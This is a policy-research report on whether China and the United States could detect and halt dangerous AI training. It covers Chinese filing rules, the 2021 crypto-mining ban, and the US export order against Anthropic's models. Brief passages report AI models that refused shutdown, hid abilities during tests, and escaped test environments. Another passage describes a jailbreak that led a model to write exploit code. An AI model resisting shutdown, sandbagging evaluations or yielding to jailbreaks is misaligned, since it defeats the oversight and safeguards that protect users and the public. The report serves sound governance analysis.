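Article 2 of the Interim Measures applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China", in the translation by the law firm Han Kun (2023), which concludes that they exclude research and internal applications. The Library of Congress (2023) also reads the article as explicitly excluding the development and use of generative AI that does not serve the public. The draft of April 2023 contained no such exclusion. The ministries added it in the final version, so they exempted research deliberately.

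Within those limits, the rules apply widely. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, so a company cannot avoid filing by selling its model to app makers instead of running an app. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had applied the procedure to some products meant only for business customers. The text covers only services offered in Chinese territory, so it does not cover a service that only foreigners can use. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch abroad first while they waited for approval at home.

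The Interim Measures contain rules on training, but these apply only to service providers. A provider must, for example, use lawful data sources and respect intellectual property, and inspectors may ask it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data. Training a model breaks no rule in the Interim Measures if the model stays inside the company.

The Interim Measures do not mention open weights, so it is less clear how they apply to a company that releases them. On a literal reading, a company that only uploads weights provides no service, because it generates no content for anyone. A Chinese business that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them does provide a service and has to file. The CAC could argue for a broader reading, since the definition of a provider covers services offered through an interface "or other means". This has seldom mattered in practice,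 because the best-known Chinese developers of open models also run chatbots and deal with the CAC anyway.

The government has so far allowed such releases. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, which had just topped a leaderboard for one kind of programming. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still permitted this. Ten days before the release, Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and ensure "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers put too much emphasis on the call to encourage open source, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

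Export rules could give Chinese officials a chance to stop an irreversible model release, which the Interim Measures do not clearly provide. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. This kind of registration applies to the model itself and not just to a service built on it. But a developer does not have to register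 a model that it keeps in China, because it is not exporting it.

### The three test cases under these rules

Article 2 excludes the unreleased model in case A, so the company breaks no rule in the Interim Measures and has nothing to file. The CAC could still discover the model if the company used its output to train a released chatbot, because a truthful answer to an inspector's question about training data would reveal it. The CAC could also hold up the company's other products until the project stopped, because it can withhold acceptance of a filing until it is satisfied. That pressure could be severe for a company that depends on new releases, but the CAC would first have to know about the project, and none of the filing rules require the company to report it.

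The small group in case B has no product, no filing and no pending application that officials could delay. Its duties would begin on the day it opened a chatbot to the public. The provider renting it 1,000 chips has no duty under the Interim Measures to ask what the chips are computing or to report a large customer, so the authorities would have to find the group by other means.

The exclusion of non-public development is enough by itself to put the military or state laboratory in case C outside the rules. In addition, the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures are all civilian, and China's armed forces make their own regulations. If Chinese law banned such projects, the leadership would have to exempt the laboratory in writing, and a foreign government could learn of the project if that document leaked. Under the present rules the laboratory needs no exemption, so no such document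 exists.

Officials may require more than the regulations do. The regulations called only for an assessment and a filing, but officials added testing before release, and companies complied. This worked because every company involved wanted the CAC's permission to reach the public. A developer with no interest in reaching the public has much less reason to come forward.

### What the newer documents add

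China has published a good deal about advanced AI since 2023, much of it about dangers that the filing rules leave out. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0, from September 2025, to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 gave more than 30 recommendations covering the stages from research to use, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in version 2.0 growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

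TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, with a preface that describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also includes a chapter of safety guidelines for model research and development, the stage a ban would have to cover.

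If models hide their abilities, as the warning suggests, the filing system may miss them, because it relies on officials questioning a finished model through a test account. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, has acknowledged other weaknesses. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang calls for regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to check how well a model's safeguards work, and describes all of this as an urgent gap.

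None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The *Basic Security Requirements* were also formally a technical document, but in practice they became the standard a chatbot has to meet. The CAC could make them the standard because it controlled the filing, but research has no filing to which it could attach version 3.0's guidelines. The framework also names promoting innovation as its first priority.

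The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding and has included an article on AI since January 2026. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes the article as mainly a policy signal because it puts no new binding obligations on AI developers.

*China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is turning its principles on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, into concrete rules, partly to keep decisions about an agent's actions with its user. A rule that does this applies to agents already in use but not to the training that produced them. TC260 also released ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026, but the World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based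 and reference technical document".

Ethics review comes closest to a binding control on research. Since December 2023, national measures have required institutions working in sensitive areas of science, including AI, to get an ethics committee's approval before starting a project. Some projects need a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. The 2026 rules on ethics review set out a version of this procedure for AI. The procedure's weakness as a barrier to AGI is that the institution's own committee normally does the first review, and its members would have to veto their employer's most valuable project.

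| Instrument | Binding? | Covers training that leads to no public service? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm provisions (2022) | Yes | No |
| Deep-synthesis provisions (2023) | Yes | No |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | No |
| *Basic Security Requirements* (2024) | In practice, as a condition of filing | No |
| Science and technology ethics review (since 2023) | Yes | Yes, for sensitive research |
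| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Yes, as advice |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but with no new duties for developers | No |

### Moving control from release to training

To control training, China would need a rule that covers how developers use their chips, whether or not they ever offer a service. The simplest version would amend the Interim Measures to require anyone planning a training run above a stated number of operations to report it beforehand and wait for an answer. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose could serve as the thresholds. The seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures could make this change without going to the legislature.

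Ministries could not give the new rule much force by themselves. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's own regulations cannot create a licence, and under the Administrative Penalty Law they can set only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines. The "filing" of chatbots avoids the first limit because, on paper, it is less than a licence. An open ban on training, backed by prison or the closure of a company, would require action by the State Council (China's cabinet) or the national legislature.

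An AI law would be the obvious place for frontier safety rules. The government announced plans for one in 2023, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote drafts with provisions on frontier safety. The wording of the official legislative plans has since changed. AI Safety in China reports Zhang's argument that Beijing has not given up but now prefers to add AI provisions to many existing laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law is consistent with that approach, and its AI article suggests that such provisions may require little. Expert drafts of an AI law were still circulating in October 2026.

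Ethics review offers a quicker route because the procedure already exists and begins before the research does. The authorities could add large training runs to the list of projects that need outside experts' approval. That would close part of the gap in case A, provided the experts were independent of the company and somebody checked whether it had reported its runs honestly.

Case B would need a different duty, requiring the data centres and cloud companies that own the chips to identify customers who rent many of them for a long time and report those customers to a regulator. The CAC and its partner ministries could not cover the military laboratory in case C by amending their rules, because the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, makes the rules for the armed forces. The commission would have to impose the ban on its own institutions.

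## How far China can shut down an activity across its territory

If China banned dangerous training runs, officials would have to enforce the ban in data centres, offices and laboratories across the country. Earlier bans give some idea of how well they would do. The closest precedent is the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, because it also targeted warehouses full of computers that use a lot of electricity.

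### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. More guesses bring more coins but use more electricity, so miners go where electricity is cheap. In China they went to the coal regions of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and, in the rainy season, to the dams of Sichuan. Analysts measure mining by its hash rate, the number of guesses per second.

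Inner Mongolia acted first, proposing in late February 2021 to close all its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April to meet Beijing's emissions targets, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2021). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes one region that had opened a platform where the public could report miners. On 21 May, a State Council committee under Vice Premier Liu He announced a national crackdown, citing financial risks. Sichuan had courted miners until then, but on 18 June it ordered 26 mining projects to close. One of them, a warehouse of 80,000 machines in a remote county, shut down at 9 p.m. the next day, 29 days after the committee's announcement.

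The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and ten other bodies issued detailed rules only in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the rules prohibited new mines, forbade power companies to supply miners and made the ban a criterion for grading local governments on energy saving. Existing mines had to pay a surcharge of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour while they wound down. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan, roughly three times the ordinary commercial price of power. Courts then began to treat mining contracts as void, so miners could no longer enforce agreements with suppliers and hosts.

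The September document was a notice, which ranks below both laws and ministries' formal regulations. Beijing had already closed most of a national industry when it issued the notice. So the limits on what Chinese ministries can do without legislation matter less than they seem to, at least when the leadership has made its wishes clear and the targets are private businesses.

Local governments later enlisted data centres. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) told every data-centre operator in the city to search its own sites, check whether any customers were mining cryptocurrency, and sign a pledge by 25 June not to take part in mining. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and penalties in the city's credit system. China could use the same method to apply a limit on AI training to companies that rent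 out chips.

### How much mining survived

The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its figures for the period before the ban are in Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, and those for the months after the ban are in the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). For late 2025, TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports an estimate by the mining company Luxor.

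| Period | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.05% | Luxor |

Neither the zero nor the sudden return is believable as it stands. The Cambridge team relies on locations reported by a few mining pools, which combine the machines of many miners. The pools behind the 2021 figures had only about 37% of the network's computing power, and a miner who connects through a foreign proxy server appears to be abroad. The researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on such a scale within a month. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped for long, hid their location behind foreign servers during the summer and then grew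 more confident.

Their own numbers support this explanation. Between August and September 2021, the hash rate of the whole network grew by about 16 exahashes (16 quintillion guesses) per second, while China's reported hash rate rose from nothing to more than 30. The reported total for all other countries must therefore have fallen by about 14, even though miners were setting up abroad at the time. Much of the hash rate that appeared to return to China in September had probably been there in August.

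The June shutdown was still real. The world's total mining power is hard to disguise, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. According to Caixin, it fell by 48% between 13 May and 21 June, close to China's estimated share in April. Most likely, nearly all Chinese miners switched off for some weeks, and then enough of them restarted to bring China back to a little under half its earlier share.

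Luxor's estimate suggests that the ban never fully stopped mining in China. It puts Chinese mining in late 2025 at about 145 exahashes per second, roughly the hash rate of the entire world in January 2021. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so reaching that rate takes fewer warehouses than it did then. But four years after the ban, China was still the third-largest mining country, behind the United States and Russia. TheMinerMag also mentions unconfirmed rumours that police raids in Xinjiang seized hundreds of thousands of machines.

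### How the hidden miners avoided discovery

In December 2021 CNBC interviewed a cryptocurrency miner in Sichuan, nicknamed Ben, for a report that NBC Washington also carried. Ben ran 1,000 machines on grid power, spread around the country wherever friends had a spare industrial connection. Another 5,000 ran on hydropower at two sites in Sichuan, of 12 and 8 megawatts. At one site Ben had leased an entire power plant that was not connected to the main grid. A mining pool helped Ben set up a server that made thousands of machines look like five.

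The authorities nearly caught Ben anyway. According to Ben, the state-owned operator China Telecom watches for suspicious activity and alerts the central government. The central government passes the case to the province or town, which telephones the power plant. When that call came, the plant's owner, who liked Ben, covered up the mine. Ben switched off for a few days, disguised the network traffic better and started again. The central government had detected the mine but depended on a local businessman to confirm it.

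Large miners with money and foreign contacts moved abroad, and small ones could hide. Medium-sized miners did worst, because they could not easily move and their power use was conspicuous. By late 2021, miners in China considered a single site above one megawatt sizeable. The 1,000 chips in case B would draw about 1.5 megawatts with their servers and cooling, less than a tenth of the power Ben was using at the two hydropower sites.

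Officials found some very small operations. In Jiangsu they traced about 4,500 internet addresses used for mining, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). The miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, only 0.01% of the province's electricity. Investigators could find them because mining machines constantly exchange data with a pool, and investigators can trace an internet address to a power company account.

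About a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses belonged to public institutions. In neighbouring Zhejiang, the Party's anti-corruption agency penalised nearly 50 people for mining, 21 of whom worked for state companies or Party bodies. Ouyang (2021), in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, reports that the NDRC made state-owned miners a priority that November. People inside the state had broken the ban to profit from cheap public electricity, but the campaign reached at least some of them, which suggests that Beijing sometimes enforces its rules against its own institutions.

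### How far mining resembles AI training

A training run needs no contact with a mining pool, so investigators using the method that worked in Jiangsu would find little. AI chips also have many legal uses, unlike mining machines, which do only one thing, so an inspector who found a room full of them would still have to establish what they were computing. Investigators would also have less time to find a training run than a mining operation, which continues for years. Ben was still in business seven months after the order of May 2021, while 1,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in about four months.

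Other differences would make AGI development easier to police than mining. Each mining machine works alone, so Ben could spread them among friends, but chips that train one large model normally need very fast connections and are much easier to use in one building. Good AI engineers are also scarcer than people who can run a mining machine, and their colleagues may reveal what they are doing. The penalties for mining were mild. The September notice did not make mining a crime, and some miners restarted because they doubted that Beijing was serious. A ban on AGI with long prison sentences and sustained attention from China's leaders would deter more people.

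A ban on AGI training may also need to be more complete than a ban on cryptocurrency mining. Cutting mining by half is a large achievement if the aim is to save electricity or reduce financial risk, but if one secret training run could cause a catastrophe, stopping half of such runs is not enough.

### Local officials who protect computing businesses

Data centres bring local leaders tax revenue, electricity sales and a reputation for modern industry, as well as the growth and investment that Beijing rewards. In 2019 Sichuan set up zones to attract industries that could use its surplus hydropower. Caixin describes a local mine owner who became a regular guest at government events, where officials praised the owner's business for helping to lift people out of poverty. Since 2022 a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has steered data centres towards inland provinces with cheap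 power, so the same provinces now have Beijing's approval to compete for AI computing.

The most serious known case of officials protecting cryptocurrency mining was in Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. From 2017 to 2020, Jiumu Group Genesis Technology ran 160,000 mining machines there and used a tenth of the city's electricity, according to Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*. The city's Party chief, Xiao Yi, presented the company as a big-data and cloud-computing business and helped it raise 2.4 billion yuan in government financing. He had departments invent statistics to conceal the company's power use and told it to stage a performance for visiting inspectors.

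Beijing removed Xiao from office in 2021, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison* (Shen, 2023) reports that the charges also included about 125 million yuan in bribes, so the sentence is a poor guide to what an official would face for protecting a computing project alone. It probably still frightened other officials. But Xiao had for several years hidden a site that used a tenth of a city's power, and a city leader could hide an AI cluster more easily because he could truthfully describe it as a data centre.

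### Ant and Didi

Beijing can act much faster against a large company with a known address. Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. In late October Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. The regulators summoned him and Ant's executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ant then had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and Ant paid a fine of about 7 billion yuan that July.

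Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the CAC had urged it to wait. Two days later the CAC opened a review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year and paid an 8 billion yuan fine. The app returned to the app stores in January 2023.

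In both cases the order took effect within days, and neither company openly resisted. But regulators had approved Ant's listing only weeks before they stopped it, and Didi had already raised $4.4 billion when the CAC acted. Existing customers could keep using both companies' services. The authorities were responding to public events, and they wanted to discipline the two companies, not abolish their activities. Ant and Didi also had profitable businesses to protect, which gave them good reason to obey. A company that expected AGI to be worth more than its whole existing business would have less reason to do so.

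### The gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A woman had already given birth to twin girls from two of the embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty.

Investigators in Guangdong province found that the project had begun in 2016, that it had used a forged ethics approval, and that He Jiankui had started recruiting couples in March 2017. The university where he held a post said it had not known about the project. Several scientists abroad had known, but none alerted the Chinese authorities in time. He Jiankui did not enter the trial in a public register until November 2018, after the birth.

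The authorities halted He's work within days of the story breaking, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then a third edited child had been born, from a pregnancy that began before the discovery. Legislators made implanting edited embryos a crime from March 2021.

To create gene-edited babies, He Jiankui needed a laboratory, a small team and access to fertility treatment, and he worked in one of China's richest and most closely governed cities. A forged document got him past ethics review, the one binding control that also covers unreleased AI research. He was caught because he wanted recognition and planned to present the work. A group that wanted to quietly use or sell a prohibited model would have no such motive. In another case, foreign scientists exposed China's illegal emissions of the banned gas CFC-11, though the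 offenders were factories rather than a small team.

### Orders to AI companies

Beijing has also begun to tell AI companies what they may buy and where their employees may travel. In the summer of 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, and Nvidia's sales of the chip to China soon became negligible. In September the CAC reportedly told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. Later that autumn officials reportedly ordered state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign chips.

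These instructions quickly curbed open purchases by well-known companies. They did not stop the smuggling of better chips, and some Chinese companies reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. A ban that applied only within China would not cover this overseas training. Beijing would have to extend the ban to Chinese companies abroad or rely on host countries to enforce their own.

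The state can also control AI developers by restricting their travel. In 2025 the authorities reportedly advised prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such measures keep skilled people within reach of the police but do not show what those people are building.

The fullest example is Manus, a company that makes an AI agent. It moved from Beijing to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. The American company Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January and that the authorities ordered the two companies to undo the deal on 27 April. Quartz (2026) reports that in March officials had called the founders,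 Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and forbidden them to leave the country.

Meta shut Manus out of its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Beijing had shown remarkable reach by reversing a finished deal between a Singaporean company and an American one. However, this took eight months, and Manus was inside Meta for five of them. Former Manus employees continued to work at Meta's Singapore office while the founders were stuck in China. An order to undo a deal cannot make the buyer's engineers forget what they learned, nor could an order erase knowledge of a training method that had spread before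 officials stepped in.

### Who would enforce a limit on AI

No Chinese agency has the job of finding and stopping dangerous AI training. According to the Asia Society, several bodies each hold part of the necessary power. The last column of the table is an inference from these bodies' current work.

| Body | Present work | Likely part in enforcing a limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithms and data security | Pressure on companies with public products |
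| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Technical rules for data centres and cloud companies |
| NDRC | Economic planning and data-centre infrastructure | Coordination, project approvals and electricity |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Control over universities and research institutes |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police, cybercrime and network security | Searches, seizures and arrests |
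| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Secret projects and foreign links |
| Central Military Commission | Command of the armed forces | Military laboratories, through its own channel |

The NDRC would be a natural coordinator. It led the campaign against cryptocurrency mining, and its office for reviewing foreign investment issued the order on Manus after the commerce ministry had opened the case. But the NDRC also plans the expansion of China's data centres, so the same officials would both promote and police AI computing. The CAC has a faster route to China's leaders. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above it, and the Asia Society expects its warnings to reach the leadership quickly.

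The military has its own system for following private AI work. Since 2018, small teams under the Central Military Commission have looked for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen and connected them with military users. These teams might discover a prohibited private project before the police did, and they might want to keep it going.

Mining was easier to stop in this respect, because no powerful agency wanted it to continue. The planners wanted to save energy, the financial regulators wanted less speculation, and the police had no use for the product. An order to stop a leading AI laboratory would disrupt the plans of several agencies in the table, and each could ask the leadership for an exception.

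### What Beijing can know about who holds chips

Beijing does not appear to have a complete register of AI chips and their owners, but it could assemble much of one from existing records. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers know whom they supply, and customs officers record legal imports. Large data centres need official approval and a grid connection, and the electricity companies are mostly state-owned. The biggest cloud companies and telecoms operators would answer a request from the NDRC or the police within days.

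The records are weakest for smuggled chips, which customs never registered, and for chips that have changed hands since their first sale. Buyers of smuggled Nvidia chips used to hide their purchases mainly from the American government, but now that Beijing discourages such purchases, they have a reason to hide them from their own government too. An amnesty might persuade many owners to register their chips, but not those who planned to break the ban.

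Companies may also resist an inventory of their chips. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, has met resistance in trying to list the data held by large companies, according to the Asia Society. Chips are easier to count than data, but a company that valued its independence might under-report both. Even with a list of owners, the authorities would need usage records from the operators, or inspectors who could check the machines, to know what the chips were being used for.

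### What this means for the three test cases

In case A, China could almost certainly stop the company once its leaders had decided to. Ant and Didi obeyed within days, and even Sichuan's cryptocurrency mines closed within about a month. China is more likely to fail earlier, either because its leaders don't learn that the unreleased model exists or because they don't agree to give it up. Proof that a leading AI company had kept training for months despite an order from the top leadership would undermine this conclusion. A documented case of Beijing halting a valuable training run on safety grounds would greatly strengthen it, since no such case is publicly known.

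In case B, China would probably catch some groups and miss others. A group that rented its chips from a large cloud company would be fairly easy to find if the company had to report such customers. A group that bought smuggled chips and put them beside a small dam, or in a data centre in a city with a friendly mayor, could well finish a four-month run before it was found. The best evidence would be a blind test in which one part of the government set up several clusters of 1,000 chips and another part had to find them. The verdict should change if the searchers found nearly all of the clusters within a few weeks, if China set up a working chip register, or if reliable data showed that hidden mining had fallen close to zero after a determined campaign.

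This record tells us least about Case C. China's leaders can close a military laboratory whenever they choose, and Xi's purges of senior officers suggest that rank does not protect an officer. But Xiao Yi and the state-company miners were defying Beijing, and a secret laboratory approved by the leadership would not be. Civilian agencies could not inspect the laboratory, and none of the cases above involved a military project. The verdict would improve if the Central Military Commission issued a binding ban, gave inspectors independent of the laboratories' chain of command access to military computing sites, and punished officers who broke the rule.

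## What the United States can use to stop an AI developer

The clearest test of American power over an AI developer began at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department, a private order telling one company that it needs an export licence. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners inside the United States, even the company's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

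### The order against Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable to the general public with strong protection against misuse, and Mythos, with fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

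The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complained that officials had offered the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic obeyed, but argued that the flaw was minor and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. In its later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. These results supported its claim that the flaw was minor, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in them. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

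The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

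Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help official testers, and computing power for their research.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation allows it to require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce stretched both grounds. It had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that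 using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce withdrew the order, a court has little reason to rule on it, and the legality of such orders is still unsettled. A challenge would also be hard to win, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agencies' actions.

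The order took effect within hours, without a hearing or a judge's approval, about as fast as Beijing stopped Ant's share sale. A company that had already verified its users' citizenship could have kept its American customers, so developers now have a reason to verify citizenship in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to find out which foreign staff could reach such models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents.

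The choice of target is harder to defend. Anthropic's tests suggest that a Chinese model could already do what the Amazon researchers made Fable do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private orders to individual companies. A foreign government would find it hard to treat such orders as evidence of consistent policing, because it cannot read them or predict when the next one will come.

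### Whether an export order could stop training

An export order controls who receives something. Under the export regulations, a company exports when it sends an item out of the country or releases technology to a foreign person in the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Americans who train a model in the United States for their own use export nothing, so Anthropic could lawfully have continued training the successors to Fable and Mythos during the 18 days when those models were unavailable.

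Commerce could still disrupt a training run if it knew about the model. Leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a letter naming an unreleased model could make the company remove them from the project. The work would slow down, perhaps badly, but the company could legally continue with its American staff and permanent residents, who do not count as foreign persons under these rules.

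The power is also uncertain when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because the regulations generally exempt information that anyone can freely obtain. Commerce might argue that the first upload is an export, but it would have to win that argument before the upload happened.

### Other federal powers

The table separates stopping a training run from stopping a release. A law that only requires a company to report what it is doing helps the government find a dangerous project but does not let officials stop it.

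| Instrument | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Only by excluding foreign staff | Yes, to foreign nationals |
| Defense Production Act | Untested; can require reports | Untested |
| Emergency economic powers | Only where foreigners have an interest | Only where foreigners have an interest |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Only with the company's agreement |
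| California's SB 53 | No; requires reports | No; requires reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; requires reports | No; requires reports |
| White House Accord | No; asks companies to monitor it | No; asks companies to monitor it |

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to help supply the Korean War, allows the president to put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could try to use the allocation power to direct chips or data-centre space away from a dangerous project. But Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and a company would argue that an order to stop work contradicts that purpose. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

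A later part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry and is more directly connected with AI. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report any training run above 10^26 operations, their safety tests, and any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Commerce proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the rules took effect. Under those rules, the government would have learned about the company in case A, provided its run was large enough. The group in case B has 1,000 H100s, which can do about 10^18 operations a second at peak, a hundredth of the threshold for reporting a cluster.

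The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 carries heavier penalties, up to 20 years in prison. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The government could use this power to freeze foreign money in an AI project or bar a foreign company from renting American chips. In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules under the law that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training large models. The law gives officials little power over an American company with American money and customers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would read it narrowly if a president used it to forbid research at home.

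The Pentagon can punish a developer financially by designating it a supply-chain risk, as it did to Anthropic in February 2026. The designation keeps a company's products out of defence work and can also lose it business with contractors that want to keep the Pentagon as a customer. It does not forbid the company to train or release models. The dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

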